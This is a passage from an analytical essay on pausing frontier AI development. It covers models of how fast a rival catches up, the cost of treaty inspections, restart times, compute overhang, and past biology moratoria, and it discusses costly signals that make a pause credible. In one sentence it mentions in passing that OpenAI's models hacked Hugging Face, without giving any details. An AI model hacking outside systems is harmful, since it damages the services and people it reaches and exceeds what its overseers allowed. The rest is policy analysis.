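If a leader halted, a rival three to seven months behind would take anything from three months to more than a year to catch up. The low end assumes that the rival copies nothing, and nobody has measured how much any rival copies. Gan calculated the share of progress that comes from copying using two estimates from the AI Futures Project, and the result varies a lot with those estimates. If China needs a year to catch up, copying supplies 94 per cent of its progress if the leader is four months ahead and 58 per cent if the leader is eight months ahead. The measured gaps also cover only released models, and a leader's closest rival may be another closed developer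 that is much closer behind.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, the stock of chips keeps growing while both sides pause. The new chips are used to serve customers or for safety research, so the gap between the two countries doesn't change. But a follower that breaks the agreement in the second year has far more chips available than it had on the first day.

At the rate of compute growth Gan assumes, the follower's own research doubles in speed each year. Copying doesn't speed up, since it depends only on the gap. Doubling the research speed (a) in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts it to 5.1. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

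Inspectors therefore have to get faster as the pause goes on. If they need ten months to find a breach, they would find it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. Someone watching only the two countries' best models would see no reason for inspections to speed up.

The effect depends on chips accumulating during the pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement in Gan's main example would fail about eight months earlier. A pause that also froze the number of chips would remove most of the effect. The researcher Tom Davidson has made a related criticism of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a five-year pause between the United States and China, calling the resulting compute overhang "dry tinder". In response, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* suggests a version that holds AI back mainly by limiting compute, which would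 also be easier to enforce.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

A response window is useful only if someone finds the breach in time, and inspectors cost money. Gan asks whether two governments would pay for enough of them. In the example, each government values survival at 1 and control of the most advanced AI at 4. They share that control equally if both pause or both race. Racing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

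| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Value to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| One advances and the other never answers | 20% | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the one that waits |

The value of a joint pause, for example, is a 90 per cent chance of surviving with half the control, worth 3, minus 0.2 for the pause's drawbacks.

A government that complies gets a certain payoff of 2.5. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other side does and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent. With a window of 12 months, inspectors could achieve that even if they took 31 months on average to find a breach. A shorter window requires faster and more expensive inspectors.

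Each government gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys inspectors who would take 18 months on average to find a breach. They need a window of at least 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance of finding it in time. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Response window with an instant restart | Slowest inspectors that still deter (average time to find a breach) | Will both governments pay? |
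|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 18.5 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement can no longer hold on these terms. Plan A's pause would have to last more than three times as long. If the cost of monitoring is halved, the agreement can hold until month 31.8, but if it is doubled, the agreement can't start at all. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and so worth more to each of them, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5.

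Even while the agreement holds, a breach would succeed about two times in three. The one-in-three chance of failure is enough to make cheating a bad bet in the example, but few governments would find it reassuring. If the two governments insisted on catching nine breaches in ten, they would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either would pay for.

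All this applies to secret breaches, but if a country resumes openly, the other side knows at once and has the whole window to respond. Inspections can't prevent an open breach, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes responding first with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

### The two effects of a quick restart

The dates so far are based on the assumption that the leader can restart as soon as inspectors report a breach. Any delay in restarting shortens the time it has to respond.

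| Leader's restart time | Catch-up time needed | Last date at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 1 month | 7.9 months | Month 14.8 |
| 2 months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |

Each month of restart time shortens the agreement by about four months. A leader that had kept everything and could return to full pace in two weeks could support the agreement until about month 17. If the leader had given up its chips and data centre and rebuilt in about 18 weeks, matching the fastest construction so far, the agreement would last only until about month 3. If restarting took a year, the agreement could never begin.

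A pause that is easy to undo can weaken or strengthen the agreement, depending on which country can undo it quickly. A rival that can break out quickly leaves less time to respond, but a compliant country can make better use of that time if it can restart quickly too. In this model, the follower finds cheating more attractive when the leader can restart only slowly, so making every restart as slow as possible has a drawback.

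Both countries usually have the same kind of equipment under the same rules. Suppose a treaty removed the fast links between chips, and putting them back took three months. That would add three months to both the follower's breach and the leader's response, leaving the response window unchanged. A restart barrier lengthens the window only if it delays a secret breach by more than it delays an open response. This could well happen, since a country hiding the work from inspectors can't use all its engineers and suppliers.

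A barrier can also help by making a breach easier to see. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last until month 25.4 even if the leader needs two months to restart, which is longer than it lasts with an instant restart and full monitoring costs. A designer who had to choose might therefore accept a somewhat slower restart in return for much cheaper monitoring.

The leader can also cheat, in which case the follower needs time to respond. Gan assumes the follower would have 12 months throughout the pause. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

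### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with few chips has to rely on copying, which slows as the follower gets close to the leader. One with many chips can do more of its own research and doesn't slow down. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and changes only how it makes progress. When copying falls from 81 to 41 per cent of that progress, the follower catches a halted leader in 7.6 months instead of 12, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.5. A follower that does no copying but has as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two governments would pay for, so the agreement never starts. Halving the price of monitoring would let it start.

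Gan also calculates how far ahead the leader must be for an agreement to begin if the follower does no copying. The required lead is 11.6 months against a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months against one with half as much, and 4.9 months against one with a quarter as much. Measured gaps range from three to seven months, so they would be enough only against a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute, and only towards the upper end of that range.

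If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead on the first day, so the response window as defined so far is zero. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is of little use. If a country can exploit a lead only once it is worth 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If nine months' worth is enough, it can hold until month 5.7, and if six months' worth is enough, the agreement never starts.

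The last date also depends on what each side expects to win in an open race. If both expect the leader to end up with 55 per cent of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from pausing, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

Two firms in the same country may be more evenly matched than two rival powers, so on this reasoning their pause needs closer monitoring, though it is also easier to monitor. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules, but that an agreement between states would need stronger checks built into the hardware.

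### How far to trust the dates

The estimate of month 18.9 is less precise than it looks because it rests on judgements. The six-month lead and one-year catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, which drew up its proposals in less than a week and offers several of its other figures only as examples. Gan chose the cost of monitoring for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

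The game also assumes a much lower chance of catastrophe than the scenario behind the rest of the model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and in this scenario the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but pausing is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days. None of these dates is a reliable forecast.

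Being overtaken may not matter. In Gan's example, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. This is because the leader restarts with three years' worth of new chips, while the follower, with nobody left to copy, does research at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead has value apart from who finishes first, for instance because a country could use it to attack its rival's computers.

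The model may also give the follower too little compute. In the model, the follower's own research is equivalent to what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. The AI Futures Project considers a case in which China has 20 per cent as much compute as the United States. China's chips are spread over many firms, and DeepSeek has barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute. But a government determined to break out could pool the country's chips, and it would then catch up sooner than Gan estimates.

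Yet the follower might not be able to use most of its chips in secret. Gan assumes that the follower runs its entire normal program undetected. Plan A, in which inspectors count chips, assumes that a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, out of some 200 million worldwide. A project that small would advance much more slowly, though Plan A presents its modelling of covert projects as a current best guess.

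Theft could eliminate the window. The formula treats copying as gradual, but a rival that stole the leader's weights would catch up in a day. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against other states. Better security would also help against gradual copying. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

The direction of the main result is more robust than its date. A later breach takes less time as long as the follower's compute keeps growing and the frozen gap stays the same. Assuming that AI needs 36 months rather than 18 to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts moves the last date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

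### Choosing the limit to fit a breakout time

Gan takes the level at which AI is frozen as given and asks how much time is left. Negotiators could instead decide how much time they want and set the level to match, as governments did in the Iran deal when they aimed for a year. A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would set the limit on AI so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, meaning models that can improve themselves without human help or help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons.

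The main reason for this approach is that AI speeds up AI research, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous model should take less time than going from 60 to 80. A model at 80 per cent might be harmless, but anyone who cheated from that point could reach a dangerous one before inspectors had time to catch them.

The target is long because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain. The proposal aims for a true breakout time of at least one year, which would give slow-moving institutions time to react. If negotiators plan for three years and their estimate is three times too long, they may still have one year, whereas the same error in a one-year plan would leave them four months.

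Negotiators could reach the target by allowing stronger models and fewer chips, or weaker models and more chips. If someone published a more efficient training method, negotiators would lower the limit again, if necessary by having firms erase their best models.

The proposal contrasts AI with uranium, on the grounds that having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country make the other half. This is true of the quantity of uranium but misleading about enrichment, because the last stretch to weapons grade takes very little work. Nuclear negotiators therefore faced the same problem, and one way they dealt with it was to limit how far Iran could enrich its uranium.

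The world may already be too close to AI that can improve itself for a target breakout time of two to three years. The proposal's author guessed that such AI was one to two years away, and so suggested erasing the weights of several leading models, including GPT-6. But nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The author put these six to eight months behind the frontier, so erasing everything ahead of them would restore a breakout time of only 18 to 32 months at the current pace. With the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December, it would be 15 to 27 months. Governments would almost certainly have to take chips away too.

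There is also no accepted way to calculate breakout time for AI, whereas there was one for Iran, based on its centrifuges and uranium. Estimates of how quickly AI training gets cheaper differ too widely, and nobody knows how far today's models are from dangerous ones. Two governments could look at the same data centres and disagree in good faith about whether the breakout time was one year or four.

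The breakout time would also shrink after negotiators set it. Under Gan's assumptions about compute, a breakout time of three years would fall to 26 months after one year of pausing and to about 17 months after two. To keep it at three years, the parties would have to repeatedly lower the limit or remove chips, and each time governments would have to agree to give up something the agreement had let them keep.

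## Decide whether a reversible pause is worth trying

A rival's catch-up time limits how long a leader can pause, but the leader still has to decide whether pausing is worthwhile. A developer that can undo a pause can try one and lose little. If it continues development and the model turns out to be dangerous, it may be unable to repair the harm.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out this argument for wild land. People who leave a valley alone now can still build on it later, but they can't restore it once they have built on it. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this asymmetry gives waiting an extra value, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only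 if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

In this example with invented numbers, a developer can train a powerful model now or in three months. The model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, which would have a value of 100, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, which would mean a loss of 300. Pausing means a loss of 10, but gives the developer time to run tests that may reveal the danger.

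| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | 80 − 60 | 20 |
| Pause, and the tests catch every dangerous model | 80 − 10 | 70 |
| Pause, and the tests catch half of them | 80 − 30 − 10 | 40 |
| Pause, and the tests catch none | 80 − 60 − 10 | 10 |
| Pause, and the tests catch half, but there is a 50 per cent chance of never resuming | 25 − 10 | 15 |

Pausing is better than training immediately if the tests catch more than one in six dangerous models, so even mediocre tests can justify a pause. If they catch none, the developer loses 10 by pausing and gains nothing. A developer that ignored the chance to learn would train immediately, because doing so has a positive value.

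The developer also has to be able to resume after the pause. When tests catch half the dangerous models, the pause is worth trying only if the chance of never resuming is below 40 per cent. A short restart time helps to keep that chance low, although a rival or a government could still prevent the developer from resuming.

Waiting loses its advantage if the harm is small and easy to repair. If the harm from a dangerous model were only 30, training now would be worth 74, more than a pause with perfect tests, so the developer would do better to build the model and learn from the results. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model in which people learn both by using a technology and by waiting, supports restraint in principle because restraint preserves the option of halting later. But it concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature,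 because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about their dangers. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

### What a pause still costs

Even a pause that goes well delays the benefits of better models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a lab that devotes all its compute to safety research for 7.5 months and then resumes its original plan. Its customers lose about 4 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years, but about half of the value over the first two. They would lose less in a pause that did not divert the chips used to serve them.

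The developer also loses revenue, mainly the extra sales a better model would have brought, since it can keep selling its existing ones. It loses the time a restart takes as well, and meanwhile its rivals get closer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

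Suppose a country's developers pause for three months and take three weeks (about 0.7 months) to restart, and a rival country would need 12 months to catch up. The pause uses 3.7 of the 12 months and leaves 8.3. In Gan's catch-up model, however, the follower gains fastest at the beginning, so the rival would close about half the gap in those 3.7 months. If the leader then returned to its old pace, it would regain about half of the lost ground within roughly five months.

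A firm that pauses alone is in a weaker position. A rival three months behind and relying only on its own research would catch up in three months, before the paused firm had begun to restart.

### Compute overhang

The first major objection is that chips keep arriving during a pause. Suppose a lab uses half its compute for capability research, and its total compute quadruples every year. After a year's pause, the same amount of research compute is only one eighth of the total. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that the lab could then follow its original plan exactly a year late, using one eighth of its compute instead of half.

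The overhang can be useful or dangerous, depending on what the lab does with the remaining three eighths. It could use them for safety research or to serve customers, or it could return them all to capability research and begin at twice the speed it had planned. The effect is much smaller after a three-month pause, because compute would have grown by about 41 per cent, enough to speed up research by about 19 per cent.

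The paper also calculates how a faster return affects the risk of catastrophe. It models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. It assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Some of the risk comes from operating a powerful model, and this risk grows the longer the lab stays at that level. The rest comes from advancing to stronger models, and the paper assumes that this part depends on how far the lab advances but not on how fast.

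On these assumptions, an overhang can make the world safer. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything, because the lab later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab spends the year operating a model that is already dangerous.

But people who worry about overhang usually worry about haste, and the paper assumes that haste does no harm. If staff who rush to the next model make more mistakes, the conclusion could reverse. The 75 per cent figure is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters give much lower estimates.

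AI Impacts argues that an overhang matters only if the limit on training ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then make up much of the lost progress. Its questions help to judge a particular pause:

- **How might the limit end?** A government could let it expire, a court could strike it down, or alarm about a foreign rival could lead to its repeal. Raising the limit in stages would avoid a sudden jump.
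- **How much does progress depend on earlier progress?** Better models bring in revenue, attract staff and help with research. A paused developer misses some of this, so it is less likely to catch up fully.
- **How bad is late but rapid progress?** AI Impacts thinks that time is especially valuable close to dangerous levels, when safety researchers have stronger models to study. Rushing through that period after a pause could waste the time when they would learn most.

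### Two scientific moratoria

A weak pause could also make politicians and the public less willing to support a longer one when the danger is greater, for example if developers stop for three months and find nothing. Other critics fear the opposite, that a temporary pause could become a lasting ban. Biologists have twice stopped research, and those cases help to test both fears.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No law required anyone to stop, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California.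 They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed with detailed rules in 1976.

The seven-month pause gave scientists time to sort the experiments by risk and agree on precautions, but it produced little direct evidence of how dangerous the experiments were. Some of the best evidence came later in the decade, when researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus itself. Berg's letter had asked scientists to postpone experiments of this kind. The pause helped them do the experiments safely, but they had to resume work to learn that their fears had been exaggerated.

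In the second case, the US government stopped new funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. It acted after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later made exceptions for ten. It did not bind researchers who relied on private or foreign money.

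During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits and consulted an advisory board. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The study could compare the risks of different experiments, but poor records of laboratory accidents made it hard to estimate how likely an outbreak was. Funding became available again in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing the riskiest proposals.

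Neither pause became permanent, but the gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years. It was due to end when the government adopted a new policy, and nobody had set a date for that, whereas Berg's group had called for a meeting early the following year. Even a pause with a stated end date can overrun. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to some of the same gain-of-function work, and it lasted a year.

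The earlier gain-of-function pauses don't seem to have used up political will either, since a presidential order again halted federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, though the order suggests that the 2017 rules had not settled the dispute. These cases are only a rough guide to AI, because biologists did not return to several times as much equipment, and few faced rivals with so much to gain.

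### Pausing together after a failed test

A pause costs a developer less of its lead if its rivals stop too. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to do this when one of them discovers a dangerous model:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, does the same with similar models, and holds back related research.
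3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards, with help from outside experts where needed.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard, which could be stricter than the standard that triggered the pause.

The pause is meant to give developers time to find out why the model failed the test and whether they can make it safe. The plan has four versions, which differ mainly in who can enforce the pause and who decides when it ends.

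| Version | Who enforces it | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the voluntary version the easiest to start but the least reliable. They find the shared auditor especially promising because it would test every developer's models by the same standard. But a pause could cost developers billions of dollars, so they might not trust one auditor with that much power. If developers used different auditors, a firm that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

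Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause. A low threshold would stop the whole industry too often, while a high one could miss a dangerous model. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that doesn't settle which capabilities are dangerous enough.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

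In November 2026, Amodei proposed a narrower restraint for any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, its developer could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Developers could keep training in the meantime, so the wait should burden them less than a full pause would.

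It would also cause less delay than a full pause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effect using versions of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
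| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The delays are modest because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had argued in September for gaining an extra year or two. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. The two sets of estimates do not independently confirm each other, since both rely on the same group's modelling.

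Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland also wants a much longer wait, but thinks even 14 days would have some effect and give developers practice. That practice could be valuable if a longer wait becomes necessary, provided nobody mistakes the short one for an adequate safeguard.

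We also learn more from a wait if developers have to use it for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor. For a fixed period afterwards, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing. They could keep training it, because pausing training would let better methods build up unused and create another kind of overhang.

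Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay shows that a pause can be useful even if it hardly changes the timetable. Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. But the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It's unclear from the count how many of the problems were serious, and Anthropic might have fixed many of them without a delay.

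### When a short pause teaches something

Waiting does not always preserve a useful option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites three requirements from earlier research: a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A developer that pauses therefore needs permission to resume and a lead large enough to last through both the pause and the restart.

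A pause also needs a question that developers can answer in the time available. A few weeks may be enough to repair security flaws or find out why a model failed a particular test. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that research into the inner workings of models was too slow to be practical during a pause. AI tools have probably sped up some of that work since then, but a three-month pause is still unlikely to show whether developers can control superintelligence.

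The developer has to put its staff and chips to work on that question. In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, moving the chips from capability research to safety research for three months would reduce the danger from every later model by about 43 per cent. If the lab used all its chips to serve customers instead, the reduction would be only about 12 per cent. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so the comparison is more useful than either figure.

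If the lab learns at the same rate whenever it pauses, an earlier pause is better, because what it learns can make more of the later models safer and the current model is less dangerous to keep running. Waiting could be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive and earlier findings no longer apply to them. In the paper's scenario, both conditions must hold for a later pause to have more than a negligible advantage.

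Finally, the findings must be capable of changing what the developer does next. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A short pause could test that belief only if the company decided beforehand which results would lead it to stop, and then ran tests that could produce them.

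## Judge whether rivals should believe a pause that is easy to undo

A developer that wants its rivals to pause too needs them to believe that it will stay paused, because they have little reason to stop if they expect it to resume next month. It doesn't need to convince anyone if it is pausing only to test a model.

### Why the option to resume weakens a promise

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how people can make their commitments believable through a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller won't believe that $16,000 is his limit, because both know he could pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Going over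 the limit would now cost him at least $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take the limit seriously.

The bet works only if the buyer can't get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller could look for the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. He also warns that a threat is less believable if the other side can see loopholes in it. A pause that a developer can end whenever it likes has a very large loophole, so rivals have less reason to believe it.

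Promises need backing whenever the person making them could gain by cheating. A company benefits from the right to be sued, because few people would lend it money if they couldn't take it to court. Where no court can enforce a promise, the parties may have to remove the temptation to break it. In Schelling's example, two countries that agree not to make military use of an island may have to make it useless before they can trust each other. Developers that pause but leave their chips in place keep the means to resume, so the temptation to cheat remains.

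The political scientist James Fearon described the commitment problem in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Two states may both prefer a bargain to a war and still fail to reach it, because they can't credibly commit to keep it. This can happen even if each state knows exactly what the other wants. In Gan's example, both governments gain from a joint pause, but each would gain more by cheating undetected, and the temptation grows as chips accumulate. Both can foresee this, so a government's sincere statement of its current intentions isn't enough to reassure the other.

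### Costs that make a promise more believable

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compared two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a public pledge that voters will remember. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

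Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens next and also improves the chance of winning a war. Including both effects in one model makes bluffing possible, so a rival can't treat an expensive gesture as proof of resolve.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. The examples in the table apply Quek's scheme to an AI developer that has promised to pause.

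| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | It cancels an order for chips and loses its deposit |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | It pledges in public to pause for six months and loses customers' trust if it restarts early |
| Instalment | Over time, whether or not it means to keep its promise | It pays every month for chips that stand idle |
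| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its promise | It hands over a bond and gets it back at the end |

A reversible pause mostly imposes instalment costs, which build up as the pause continues. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware in a one-gigawatt data centre costs $30 billion. If that hardware stays useful for four years, each idle month wastes about $625 million. A developer that plans to restart as soon as it can has less reason to keep paying this than one that believes in the pause, so a rival can learn something about the developer's intentions from each month that passes. If the developer rents the chips to customers during the pause, the pause costs it much less and the rival learns less.

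Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender must keep paying from those it can stop paying. The cost of idle chips is the second kind, because the developer can end it by restarting. The rival can therefore treat what the developer has already spent on the pause as evidence, but not what it would spend in the months it has promised. Quek concludes that such instalments may need to be backed by a commitment that ties the sender's hands, such as a penalty for restarting early.

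He also tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and had backed its threat with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only at 10, while reducible costs helped even at 2. The participants were judging threats by imaginary countries, so the results apply only loosely to promises between AI developers, but they suggest that a pause backed by only a small cost might not convince any rivals.

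### What a rival can infer after six months

The numbers in this example are invented. A rival thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere about its pause or to be an opportunist who will restart as soon as that is to its advantage. A sincere leader has a 90 per cent chance of still being paused at month six, and an opportunist has a 30 per cent chance.

Imagine 200 such leaders, half of them sincere. At month six, 90 sincere leaders and 30 opportunists are still paused. The rival's belief that a paused leader is sincere should therefore rise from 50 per cent to 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. Written as a formula, this is

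(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If the leader has resumed by then, the rival should lower its estimate of the chance that the leader was sincere to 12.5 per cent, because only 10 of the 80 leaders who resumed were sincere. Sincere leaders sometimes have to restart too, perhaps because of a foreign threat.

A second six months would raise the belief to 90 per cent if leaders dropped out at the same rates as in the first. But the opportunists who last the first six months are likely to be the patient ones. If 60 per cent of them lasted another six months, the belief would rise only to 82 per cent.

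How much the rival learns depends on the difference between sincere leaders and opportunists, and several things can reduce it.

| Situation at month six | Sincere leaders who appear paused | Opportunists who appear paused | Belief that a paused leader is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden work, and pausing is expensive | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Half the opportunists who resume do so in secret | 90% | 65% | 58% |
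| All the opportunists who resume do so in secret | 90% | 100% | 47% |
| The leader was short of chips anyway | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| The rival rewards the leader for staying paused | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Secret work weakens a rival's trust in a pause more than anything else. If every opportunist can work in secret, the rival should become slightly more suspicious of a leader that appears paused, because only sincere leaders ever restart openly. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of the secret work, the rival's belief that the leader is sincere would recover to 71 per cent.

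A chip shortage also makes a pause weak evidence of a developer's intentions. A developer that is waiting for its next data centre gives up little by announcing that it won't start a large training run, so an opportunist would make the same announcement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises this problem about government spending on making AI models follow rules. Developers and governments want obedient models for their own reasons, so others can't infer much about their intentions from the spending.

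A rival also has to check which activity has stopped. In April 2026, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks and gave access to selected technology partners instead. Anthropic gave up sales, which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. But it had already built the model, so a rival could not infer that research had stopped.

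*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models how one state responds to another's behaviour. If the first state always rewards cooperation and punishes the lack of it, even a hostile state will cooperate, so the first state gets the behaviour it wants but learns less about the other's intentions. The same trade-off applies to a pause. A rival that promises to match the pause for as long as it lasts gives opportunists a reason to stay paused, and so has a weaker basis for trusting them once the promise ends.

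### Opportunists who can afford to wait

Patell and Guest are the most sceptical about instalments. They study a different promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but their argument also applies to pauses. If the gains from dominance are large enough, an aggressive state will bear every instalment that a peaceful state would, then break its promise when it is strong enough. In the example, opportunists would stay paused as often as sincere leaders, so the rival would learn nothing from the pause.

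They give two reasons why today's costs may be a poor guide. First, power could shift, and a sum that is painful now could seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Second, intentions could change, because leaders get replaced and may also become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Companies can change direction even faster than countries, as OpenAI's board did over Sam Altman in 2023.

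However, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty over a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of the book (2026). A rival that expects a friendlier government next year might not want to wait for proof that the current one is sincere.

The patient opportunist is a serious worry if AI is close to giving one side a decisive advantage. It is less of a worry in a three-month pause far from that point, when an opportunist would be motivated mainly by revenue and fear of falling behind. Those motives would push it to restart early, so a rival could still learn something by watching whether it does.

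### Openness has its own risks

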